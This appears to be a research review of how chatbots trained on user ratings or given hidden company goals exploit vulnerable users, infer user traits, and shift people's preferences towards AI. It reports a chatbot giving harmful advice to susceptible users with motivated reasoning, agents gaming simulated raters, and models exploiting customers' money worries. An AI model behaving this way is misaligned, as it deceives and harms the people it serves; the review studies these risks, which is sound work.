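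Such openly self-serving reasoning was uncommon. The chatbot nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, even when the researchers had made that claim absurd. In one test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die in agony if he took methamphetamine. The chatbot advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. In another, it reasoned that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". The researchers call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found the same pattern in five further experiments. In these, they trained the same base model towards one kind of answer and then instructed it to give another.

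The scratchpads are weak evidence of what caused the replies, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. The researchers also gave the chatbot extreme instructions, telling it to keep asking why it had its goals until it reached the root of its motivation. They chose this wording because milder versions produced vague reasoning, but pressing a model for deeper motives may lead it to invent some.

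### Would real people give such ratings?

The researchers told the simulated users what to like, so the experiments show what training does when ratings reward harm, but not whether real people give such ratings. Simulated users also have quirks that an AI can exploit. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which trained AI agents to carry out tasks for a simulated user, found that an agent can learn to exploit the simulator's predictable phrasing, which raises its training rewards without real improvement. Similarly, some of the therapy chatbot's most extreme replies may have been ones that a language model playing a gambler would rate highly but that would alarm a real gambler.

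Williams and colleagues answer that their conclusion holds if even a small minority of real users reward harmful replies, though the evidence from real people is indirect. People may reward such replies because they enjoy validation, the damage comes later, or they cannot see what the chatbot did.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for real conversations with Claude that had "disempowerment potential", meaning that they might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead users to act against their own values. Users rated these conversations favourably. However, the ratings covered whole conversations, so users may have liked other things about them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

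In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested two chatbots on 200 people, who shopped for products whose features only the chatbot could see. One chatbot had learned from simulated ratings given straight after the conversation, and it tended to claim that products met the customer's requirements when they did not. The other had learned from ratings given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out.

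| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were just as pleased with the misleading shopping chatbot until they learned what they had bought. This supports the booking result, which depends on users not seeing a failure. It supports the therapy result less, because the shopping chatbot misled customers in general rather than picking out susceptible ones.

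Meta has trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicted whether a user would add a heart to a reply, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. When they gave hearts the largest weight, the chatbot received 28% more of them in a live test, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely add a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Feedback from users who want help with something harmful is therefore likely to push such training towards harmful replies, as feedback from the simulated users did.

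The chatbot also said "bye" four times as often, because people tend to add a heart at the end of a conversation. At its worst, it said goodbye turn after turn. Chai's continuation rule, by contrast, rewarded replies that kept people writing, so two measures of user happiness can train a chatbot to behave in opposite ways. Han and colleagues reported average effects across users and types of conversation, which would not reveal whether a chatbot treated a small group differently.

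Williams and colleagues point out that two of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on platforms known to optimise for user feedback. In one, a man died by suicide after talking to a chatbot on Chai's app. The timing and the behaviour fit their account, but two cases cannot show that the training was responsible, and a role-playing chatbot might encourage harm without such training.

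### Using a weakness without changing it

The simulated gambler wanted to gamble before the conversation began, and his rating instructions stayed the same throughout. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than using the established term "feedback tampering", which suggests deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a user's preferences or values. The chatbot found out what each person would reward and supplied it, satisfying their existing preferences in a harmful way.

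The advice setting comes closest to shaping a preference, because its users were undecided and the trained chatbot made them much more likely to go ahead. But one choice by an undecided person is not a preference shift, and the enjoyment that followed was scripted. Conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, which left little time for slower forms of influence to work. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and the chatbot was not significantly more harmful than with short conversations.

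The experiments are much stronger evidence of adaptation. Without being instructed to, the same chatbot gave opposite advice to users whose notes differed only in the character traits they described.

### Larger and newer models

Williams and colleagues repeated the four basic experiments on Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of Llama-3-8B, and harmful behaviour again increased. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two other small models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Misleading or harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons, although it often stayed rare. For example, misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Each message went to a whole audience, so the models could not target individuals.

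Many recent models will exploit a person's weakness without any such training, if the company deploying them sets the wrong goal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer service assistants. They recorded which of two options each model recommended by default, then instructed it, without the customer's knowledge, to promote the other. In one conversation, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. By default, the assistant recommended the refund every time. When instructed to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

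To measure targeting, Jiang and colleagues compared replies to customers who mentioned a difficulty with replies to customers who said the opposite, such as that money was no issue. Among the nine open models, the hidden goal increased exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who were not, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who knew more. Of all 15 models, 12 used customers' distress or money worries to push the hidden goal. Only GPT-6.1 Sol rarely followed the goal, promoting the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies.

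Jiang and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could spot the exploitation from the conversation alone. General-purpose language models acting as judges were right at most 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Smaller models trained for the purpose reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from their training.

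## What chatbots infer about their users, and what personalisation adds

The chatbot that encouraged only susceptible gamblers mostly worked from notes describing each user. A chatbot without notes can still draw on the conversation, and people reveal a lot in how they write. *Language Models Model Us* reports that GPT-3.5 could accurately infer demographic facts about essay writers from their text alone. In tests like this, however, the experimenter asks the model to guess. Researchers examine a chatbot's activations to find out whether it makes such inferences without being asked, and whether they affect its answers.

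### Reading an attribute from activations

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, x. A linear probe is a simple formula for reading one attribute from that list:

p = σ(x·θ),

where θ holds one weight for each number in x, and σ turns the weighted total into a probability. To train a probe for old age, researchers collect conversations with users of known age and adjust θ until p is high for the older users and low for the rest.

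If x had only two numbers, it might be (3, −1), and θ might be (0.6, 0.8). The total would be 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, which σ turns into a probability of 73% that the user is old.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the internal activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open Meta model that is now several generations old. They lacked a suitable set of real conversations with labelled users, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were 94% accurate for gender and 96% to 98% accurate for the other three.

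Chen and colleagues got these readings by adding a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation and reading the activations at its last token. This sentence practically prompts the model to make the inference. A second set of probes read the activations at the end of the user's last message instead, so their results are better evidence of what the model infers unprompted. These probes were almost as accurate, at 91% to 96%.

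The probes were less accurate with real people than with invented ones. When 19 volunteers talked to the chatbot about clothes, travel and exercise, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. Most of the volunteers were students or researchers, so accuracy for the wider public could be quite different.

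### Changing the inferred user

An accurate probe does not show that changing the information would change what the model writes, as *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out for emotions. Researchers can test whether it would with activation steering, which replaces x with x + Nv as the model writes, where v is a direction and N sets how far to push. In the two-number example, pushing 3 units against θ changes x from (3, −1) to (1.2, −3.4), and the probe's estimate that the user is old falls from 73% to 12%. If the model then starts answering as though to a younger person, activations along that direction can influence its answers.

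Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, steering the model towards opposite types of user, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its type of user. GPT-4 got 93% to 100% of the pairs right when the researchers steered with the second set of probes, and 80% to 93% when they used the first. Some changes were worse than a shift in style. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it said that there were no direct flights.

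These success rates overstate how much inferred attributes matter in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions whose answers should vary with the attribute, and they steered ten layers at once, possibly more strongly than any real conversation would. A direction for low status might also represent poverty in general, which would change the answers even if the model didn't connect poverty with the user.

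The volunteers provided some evidence without steering. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, although he had not mentioned his gender. The dashboard, a panel beside the chat that displayed the probes' readings, showed that the model had classified him as a woman. The reading matched how the chatbot was treating him, even though it was wrong about his gender. Volunteers could also use the dashboard to change the readings. One woman got better answers when she set her gender to male, and when the man lowered his status setting, the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days.

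### Fear, doubt and need

What a person fears, doubts or needs is more useful for manipulating them than their age or income. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average for all emotions. This gave them a direction for each emotion, which they could use to detect the emotion in the model's activations and to steer the model.

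The directions activated even when users had not named a feeling. A message about someone breaking into the user's flat activated "afraid", and one about a job interview activated "nervous". But the activations did not always match what the user felt. In one test, a cheerful user reported that a dose of Tylenol had taken away all their pain and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, "terrified" became more active although the user sounded just as happy, because the model was representing the danger of the situation.

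The model also represents the user's emotions separately from those its reply will express. Across eight test messages, activations at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with activations just before the reply, which better predicted the reply's tone (0.87 against 0.59). *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament*, a commentator's summary, adds that when a user is panicking, the model's representations move towards calm.

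Sofroniew and colleagues found no good evidence that the model keeps a constantly active representation of how a particular person feels. They trained another probe to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. On conversations like those used in training, the probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most strongly had little emotional content, so the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data. They suggest that the model may instead retrieve how someone felt from earlier in the conversation when it is relevant.

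Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) study something closer to the kind of user model that manipulation would need. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, they trained decoders to extract a language model's beliefs about its user from its activations. The decoders did better than asking the model directly, worked in new contexts and predicted how the model would behave after targeted edits. In one of their examples, a chatbot infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's unfounded fears.

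These studies provide good evidence that a chatbot can represent the fear in a message, and some evidence that it can represent a trait such as paranoia. None of them has shown that a chatbot keeps track of what a particular user fears, needs or is unsure about, and chooses its replies accordingly. Steering along the emotion directions changed Sonnet 4.5's choices between tasks and how often it was sycophantic, but this tests the influence of emotion concepts in general, not of the model's representation of its user.

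### Profiles, memories and predicted states

A company can write a user model itself instead of searching for one in the chatbot's activations. ChatGPT lets people describe themselves in "custom instructions", and Gemini has a similar feature called "personal context". The simplest way to use such a description, or a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, is to add a written summary to the model's instructions before the conversation starts.

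Companies usually train chatbots on human ratings with a single reward model, which treats everyone as having the same preferences. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model to summarise information about each user, then using the summaries to personalise the reward. This could stop the majority's tastes from deciding how a chatbot treats everyone. It could also make it easier for a chatbot to learn which users reward flattery.

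Profiles and memories mostly record what people have said. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, describe a system called PUMA that also estimates what they have left unsaid. In their example, a patient says, "I've been taking the new medication for two weeks". The patient may be anxious about side effects, confidently tracking their progress or thinking of giving up, and each would call for a different reply. At every turn, PUMA does the following:

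1. It updates its probabilities for the user's hidden state, based on the new message and the expected effect of its own last reply.
2. For each type of reply it could give, it predicts the user's next state and next message.
3. It chooses the type with the lowest score. The score adds the uncertainty that would remain about the user to a penalty for predicted responses that fall short of the outcomes the system is set to prefer.
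4. It writes a reply of that type.

Suppose PUMA estimates a 40% chance that the patient wants to give up, and is evaluating whether to ask how they feel about continuing. It estimates that a patient who wants to give up would answer "I'm not sure it's worth it" 80% of the time, and any other patient 10% of the time. If the patient gives that answer, the probability that they want to give up rises to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.06), or 84%. The question is therefore worth asking even if it does nothing to encourage the patient.

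PUMA is designed to model its users and adapt to them, and it chooses what to say by forecasting the effect on the person. Luo, Zhao and colleagues tested it on counselling and healthcare conversations, where it tracked users' states more accurately than other systems based on language models and led to better long-run outcomes. The same method could keep a patient on a treatment or a subscriber on an app, depending on which outcomes the designer prefers.

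### Five days of advice, with and without personalisation

None of this shows that a chatbot with a user model changes people more than one without. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in a trial published in September 2026. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three groups:

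- **No personalisation.** The chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next.
- **Memory.** Its instructions included a running summary of the person's earlier conversations.
- **Survey profile.** Its instructions included a description of the person, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire about their personality, hobbies, life events and circumstances.

The table compares the two personalised groups with the non-personalised group. Effects are in standard deviations, and 0.2 is small for most purposes.

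| Outcome | Memory | Survey profile |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot, averaged over five days | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| Overall disclosure, as people reported it | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted from the chatbot | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted from the chatbot | +0.17 | +0.10 |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | −0.08 | −0.07 |

The suggestions came from a task at the end of the study. Participants looked for new uses for a household object and believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible ones. The researchers measured over-reliance by participants' acceptance of impossible suggestions. Only the +0.17 is statistically significant, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of outcomes they examined.

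Participants noticed the personalisation, so a failure to notice it does not explain the weak effects. Those in the personalised groups rated their chatbot as more personalised than other participants did, by 0.67 standard deviations with memory and 0.79 with a survey profile.

Closeness grew much more with time than with personalisation. It rose by 0.15 points a day in all three groups, or about 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. The average difference between the survey group and the group without personalisation was 0.06 points. People also reported deeper conversations each day and found the chatbot more competent and useful. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drove most of the changes they saw.

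Only part of that conclusion comes from a randomised comparison. The researchers assigned personalisation at random, but everyone used a chatbot every day, so the trial can't show what five days of thinking and writing about relationships would do by itself. The topic also changed daily, and some topics may invite more intimacy than others. The trial is good evidence that these forms of personalisation added little, but weaker evidence that exposure to the chatbot caused the rest. It could also have missed small effects, because the researchers planned for 380 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations and ended up with about 330.

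The number of pieces of personal information in the conversations rose faster in the memory group, which averaged 3.34 compared with 3.04 without personalisation. That difference just missed statistical significance. If it is real, people in the memory group told the chatbot more without noticing, because the groups' own reports of how much they disclosed did not differ.

On the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with a survey profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist a chatbot that seems to know them too soon, but the memory chatbot had no information about its users yet. As the researchers note elsewhere in the paper, it did have the same instructions on how to personalise as the survey chatbot, so the instructions are a better explanation for the memory group's result,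 and perhaps for both.

After five days, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Without personalisation, comfort with experts was 0.66 points below comfort with chatbots, after adjusting for how people felt at the start. The gap was 0.30 points smaller in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a questionnaire seems more like a machine than one that remembers yesterday's conversation, and so less like a substitute for a human adviser. The trial did not test this explanation.

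The trial also did little to test the hidden user model. The chatbot was instructed to use the information it had and not to speculate further about the person. Any effect of inferences like those Chen and colleagues found in the activations would have been much the same in all three groups.

### A warmer chatbot has larger effects than a chatbot with a memory

In an earlier trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied both what the chatbot remembered and how it behaved. They used activation steering to set the chatbot's personality, rather than its representation of the user. They found a direction in Llama-3.1-70B for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in the user. Adding this direction once (λ = 1) made the chatbot very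 warm, and subtracting it once (λ = −1) made it cold and formal. They tested five settings in this range.

In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these chatbots for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the chatbot could see their earlier conversations. The table gives effects in points on scales from 0 to 100.

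| Outcome | Relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding | Personal topics rather than politics | Memory rather than none |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 | +2.1 | No significant effect |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 | +3.0 |
| Feeling that AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 | +4.5 |

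Memory again made little difference, even though people whose chatbot had memory rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the others. People can also mistake warmth for personal knowledge. Among those whose chatbot had no memory, people with a relationship-seeking chatbot rated it 13 points more personalised than the rest did.

The relationship-seeking chatbots became less appealing with time. They were 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Yet their users were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended and, by the end of the month, 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Discussing personal matters raised that inclination by 7.5 points. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Both effects were strongest at a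 moderate setting, λ = 0.5, and the researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28.

This is some of the best evidence so far that a chatbot can change what people want, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random and adjusted for people's initial answers. But the change after four weeks was in stated intention, and the researchers measured it as the trial ended, so it may not have lasted. Sadness at parting rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation, and their interest in AI companionship a month later did not differ significantly between warm and cold chatbots.

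The relationship-seeking chatbots had these effects without a user model, since the researchers added the same direction for everyone at a given setting. On this evidence, a company that wanted people to seek more AI companionship would gain more by adjusting the chatbot's manner than by giving it a memory. Both trials tested average effects, though, so personalisation could still matter a great deal for a few people, as it did for the simulated users who rewarded bad advice.

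### When users follow the chatbot's suggestions

Participants in trials have assigned topics and know that researchers are recording them. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, point out that such participants may behave differently from people who use a chatbot for their own purposes. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, avoided much of this problem by asking 300 people to request their past conversations from OpenAI, under European data protection law, and donate them. The donated conversations contain 825,000 turns, each a user's message and ChatGPT's reply, and date from December 2022 to January 2026.

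Karnam and colleagues report that participants followed a direction proposed by ChatGPT in 18.3% of turns. They did not follow its proposal in another 24.6%, and it made no proposal in the remaining 57.1%. Participants therefore followed about 43% of proposals. The share of conversations in which they followed at least one rose from about 11% before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 to almost 50% afterwards.

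The researchers call this "steering", a term unrelated here to activation steering. A turn counts as successful steering if ChatGPT ends its reply with a follow-up question or a request for information, and the user accepts the offer or supplies the information. For example, ChatGPT has steered someone who wants help booking a flight if it asks which city they are leaving from and they answer. The label would also apply if ChatGPT suggested a more expensive holiday and the user accepted, though only this second exchange would plausibly have changed what the user planned to do.

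The definition of steering also affects the other findings. Participants disclosed personal data in about 60% of conversations with successful steering, compared with about 40% of those in which they only turned proposals down. But answering a personal question counts as both disclosing data and being steered, so some of this link is automatic. Longer conversations also have more chances to include a steered turn. If a user follows a proposal in 10% of turns, a two-turn conversation has a 19% chance of including at least one such turn, and a ten-turn conversation has a 65% chance. This makes it hard to tell whether steering prolongs conversations, as Karnam and colleagues suggest, or whether long conversations simply contain more of it.

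GPT-4o labelled the turns and was 75% accurate on a sample of 262 that people also labelled, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The rise after May 2024 is probably too large to be due to labelling errors alone. But by then the participants were also using ChatGPT for a wider range of purposes, including more role-play and conversations about health, which may call for more follow-up questions.

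The researchers measured what would more accurately be called "uptake of suggestions". It occurred in 42.3% of conversations where people treated ChatGPT as a companion, 34.4% where they treated it as an assistant and 25.3% where they treated it as an adviser. OpenAI could measure steering in the ordinary sense by removing the closing suggestions for a random group of users and checking whether they then discussed different subjects or made different choices from other users.

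## A month of daily conversations that shifted preferences from people to AI

A person can follow a chatbot's suggestion without their preferences changing. To detect a change, researchers have to ask people what they prefer before and after they use a chatbot. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asking whether people would rather talk about their feelings and personal problems with a person or with an AI. They ran two experiments built around a five-minute conversation and, with OpenAI, a 28-day trial.

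### Five minutes with a stranger or an AI

Participants in the short experiments described an emotional experience from the past month and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of their choice, and told them whether the partner was an AI or a human. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. Human and AI listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. After five minutes of texting, participants said whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger next time.

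Of the 529 people who talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who talked to a human. The difference was significant both among people who had first wanted an AI and among those who had wanted a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier experiences or choices influence later ones.

Most of the gap between the AI and human groups seems to come from people who talked to a human and became more willing to do so again. Based on the published group sizes, 67.7% of the AI group chose an AI at the start, and that share rose by only about 2 points. In the human group, the share fell by about 17 points from 62.2%. The comparison is rough because the first question offered "another participant" and the second "a human stranger", and because no group went without a conversation.

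Their beliefs changed in a way that fits this. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who talked to a human found their partner 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected, though no more supportive. People who talked to an AI found it 1.07 points more supportive than expected and 0.52 points less judgmental. The AI wrote about 57 words per message. The human listeners wrote about 15, but they were other paid participants, and a friend or a therapist would probably have done better.

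Among people who had wanted to talk to a human, those who got an AI were more likely to choose an AI next time than those who got a human. This was true even though the people who got an AI rated the conversation no more empathetic or enjoyable than other participants rated theirs with human partners.

### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

In the short experiments, participants chose their next partner straight after the conversation, so their answers may have reflected a passing impression. The longer trial allowed more time. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had already described its design and its effects on well-being. Participants talked to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and the analysis covers 981 of them. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three kinds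 of conversation:

- **Personal.** A daily prompt asked them to reflect on their own lives, for example on what they were most grateful for.
- **Non-personal.** A daily prompt set an impersonal task or topic, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.
- **Open-ended.** They could talk about anything.

The researchers also randomised whether people typed, spoke to a formal voice or spoke to an expressive one. Shi and colleagues adjusted for this when they analysed preferences.

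On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for venting or talking about personal issues. The options were a chatbot, a human online, a human in person and no preference, and people could tick more than one. The share who ticked the chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who ticked at least one human option fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

These shares add up to more than 100% because some participants ticked both a chatbot and a human, at least 7.5% on the first day and at least 8.4% on the last. A person could therefore start choosing AI and still choose a human. But the share choosing a human fell, so some participants who had ticked a human at first no longer did. On net, about 64 more people chose AI and about 55 fewer chose a human. After a month of daily use, people still chose humans more than twice as often as AI.

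The change depended on what people had talked about.

| Conversations | Chose AI, first day | Chose AI, last day | Change | Chose a human, first day | Chose a human, last day | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 | 82.6% | 72.3% | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 | 80.5% | 75.1% | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 | 83.1% | 81.6% | −1.5 |

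The non-personal group makes this much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. Its members used the same chatbot every day over the same weeks and answered the same surveys, yet their preferences hardly moved. The time of year, the repeated questions and growing familiarity with ChatGPT are therefore poor explanations for the shift in the other two groups. After adjusting for initial preferences, Shi and colleagues found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were 3.03 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group. Only the personal group's preference for choosing a human fell significantly more than the non-personal group's.

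Personal topics had a similar effect in the four-week British trial of warm and cold chatbots.

### Who is missing from the results

The trial enrolled 2,539 people, and 1,911 of them completed the first survey. The analysis covers 981 people, about half of those who completed that survey. Some people withdrew, and the researchers excluded others who missed too many daily tasks or surveys, sent too few messages or used the wrong mode. People who disliked talking to a chatbot had more reason to stop, so the results may describe those who liked it.

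The table contains a sign that this happened unevenly. Random assignment should give the three groups similar preferences at the start, but 31.6% of the personal group chose AI on the first day, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. With roughly 330 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. People who were uncomfortable confiding in an AI may have left the personal group more often than the others. Adjusting for initial preference corrects for this gap but not for other ways the people who stayed may have differed, such as how readily they warm to a chatbot.

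The question about preferred partners was also a side measure, not one of the four main outcomes the researchers had announced in advance. The survey asked about seven situations, including casual conversation and asking for information, and Shi and colleagues focused on personal issues because they best suited their research question.

Participants reported whom they would choose, but nobody tracked whom they actually turned to. After being paid to confide in ChatGPT for a month, some may have felt they were expected to say they were willing to continue. The last survey came at the end of the 28 days, so it doesn't show whether the shift in preferences lasted after the daily conversations stopped.

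### Comfort and confiding

Shi and colleagues also looked for behaviours in the conversations that were associated with a larger shift. A language model checked every message for 13 behaviours, six by the chatbot and seven by the user. For each one, they calculated how much the odds of choosing AI at the end rose when the behaviour was one standard deviation more common, adjusting for initial preference, topic and mode.

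| Behaviour | Odds of choosing AI multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Chatbot validates the user's feelings | 1.98 |
| User shares problems | 1.91 |
| User seeks support | 1.85 |
| Chatbot expresses affection | 1.80 |
| User discloses feelings | 1.80 |
| Chatbot expresses empathy | 1.79 |

Multiplying the odds by 1.98 raises a 32% chance of choosing AI to 48%. Twelve of the 13 behaviours predicted both more interest in AI and less interest in humans. The exception, the chatbot asking for personal information, predicted neither.

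These are correlations, and the user's behaviour is hard to separate from the chatbot's. A chatbot can validate feelings only if the user expresses some, so people who confide more will receive more validation. They may also have been more inclined to warm to an AI in the first place. The researchers tested each behaviour separately, so the figures do not show whether validation would still matter among users who confided equally. Finding out would require randomly assigning people to chatbots that validated more or less.

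### Learning what an AI can offer

People may simply have learned that AI support was better than they expected. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), by Shi and three of the same colleagues, argues that emotional support from AI usually begins by accident. Someone uses a chatbot for a routine task, mentions something personal, gets a warm reply and becomes more willing to confide in it again. The short experiments support part of this account, since a five-minute conversation raised people's ratings of AI support by a full point. Among those who had first wanted a human, ratings rose to the level at which people who preferred AI had started.

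This would be a discovery, like that of the hypothetical viewer who tried a few comedies, and would involve no manipulation. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and drew their own conclusions from the experience.

The open-ended group's results fit this reading. An automatic classifier labelled 43.1% of conversations in the personal group as emotional support, compared with 9.6% in the open-ended group, yet interest in AI rose almost as much in the open-ended group. This makes sense if people mainly needed to find out what the chatbot was like, since a few emotional-support conversations would be enough for that. If each one had pushed people a little further towards AI, interest should have risen much more in the personal group.

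OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the MIT Media Lab, reports on an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. The vast majority of conversations it assessed contained no signs of empathy, affection or support. But if a few emotional conversations are enough to change whom people want to confide in, the month-long study's result might also apply to people who rarely have them.

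People who discover that an AI is comforting are right about that, but they may still be choosing a worse confidant. They can tell at once whether a conversation felt supportive but, like the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment, they may learn only later whether it helped.

The trial also doesn't show that the shift came from what OpenAI rewarded in training, because no group used a version of the model trained with different rewards. Everyone used GPT-4o, which had probably learned partly from users' approval, and that may have made it more comforting. To test this, OpenAI would have to repeat the trial with two versions of one model, only one of which had learned from users' ratings.

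### Preferring AI without depending on it

Fang and colleagues measured four main outcomes: loneliness, contact with friends and relatives, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. Emotional dependence included feeling unable to bear losing access to the chatbot. Problematic use included failed attempts to cut down and loss of interest in other activities.

Participants changed little on average. Loneliness fell by about 0.02 points a week on a scale from 1 to 4, and social contact fell by about 0.02 points a week on a scale from 0 to 5. Because every group used a chatbot, the researchers concede that holidays or the season could explain both declines. Emotional dependence and problematic use started near the bottom of their scales and did not change significantly from week to week.

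The personal group, whose preferences had shifted most, did not become more dependent. In one of the paper's two main analyses, the group finished slightly less emotionally dependent than the open-ended group (by 0.06 points on a five-point scale) and slightly lonelier (by 0.03 on a four-point scale). That analysis probably overstates the certainty of these differences, because it lists 4,896 degrees of freedom for 981 people, which suggests that it counted each person about five times. In the other analysis, which accounts for repeated answers from the same person, none of the differences between topics or between text and voice is significant. People apparently became more willing to confide in an AI without showing the distress and compulsion that these questionnaires measure. Social contact also did not differ significantly between the personal and open-ended groups.

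Time spent with the chatbot was a better predictor. People who used it for longer each day finished lonelier and more dependent, with more problematic use and less social contact, in both analyses. But participants chose how long to stay beyond the required five minutes, and a bad month could lead someone to talk more. The random assignment to text or voice partly tests whether longer use itself causes harm. People assigned the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for those who typed, and did no worse on any of the four outcomes. The extra minutes may therefore do little harm in themselves, although benefits from the voice could have offset any harm.

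### When the chatbot takes the user's side

The month-long trial randomised what people talked about, but not how readily the chatbot agreed with them. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment that did vary this. It randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic one was instructed to affirm the user's views and reasoning. For the neutral one, a second pass through the model removed any validating language from each reply. The challenging one questioned the user's reasoning.

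Participants who used a chatbot had 12 conversations with it, each on a topic they picked from a list of 16. The researchers chose topics involving questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical agreement could do harm. Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to close friends and family.

People in all groups leaned towards friends and family over AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The effect is small (0.19 standard deviations), but it comes from randomly varying the chatbot's behaviour, unlike the correlations in the month-long trial. The difference appeared early and lasted through all three weeks.

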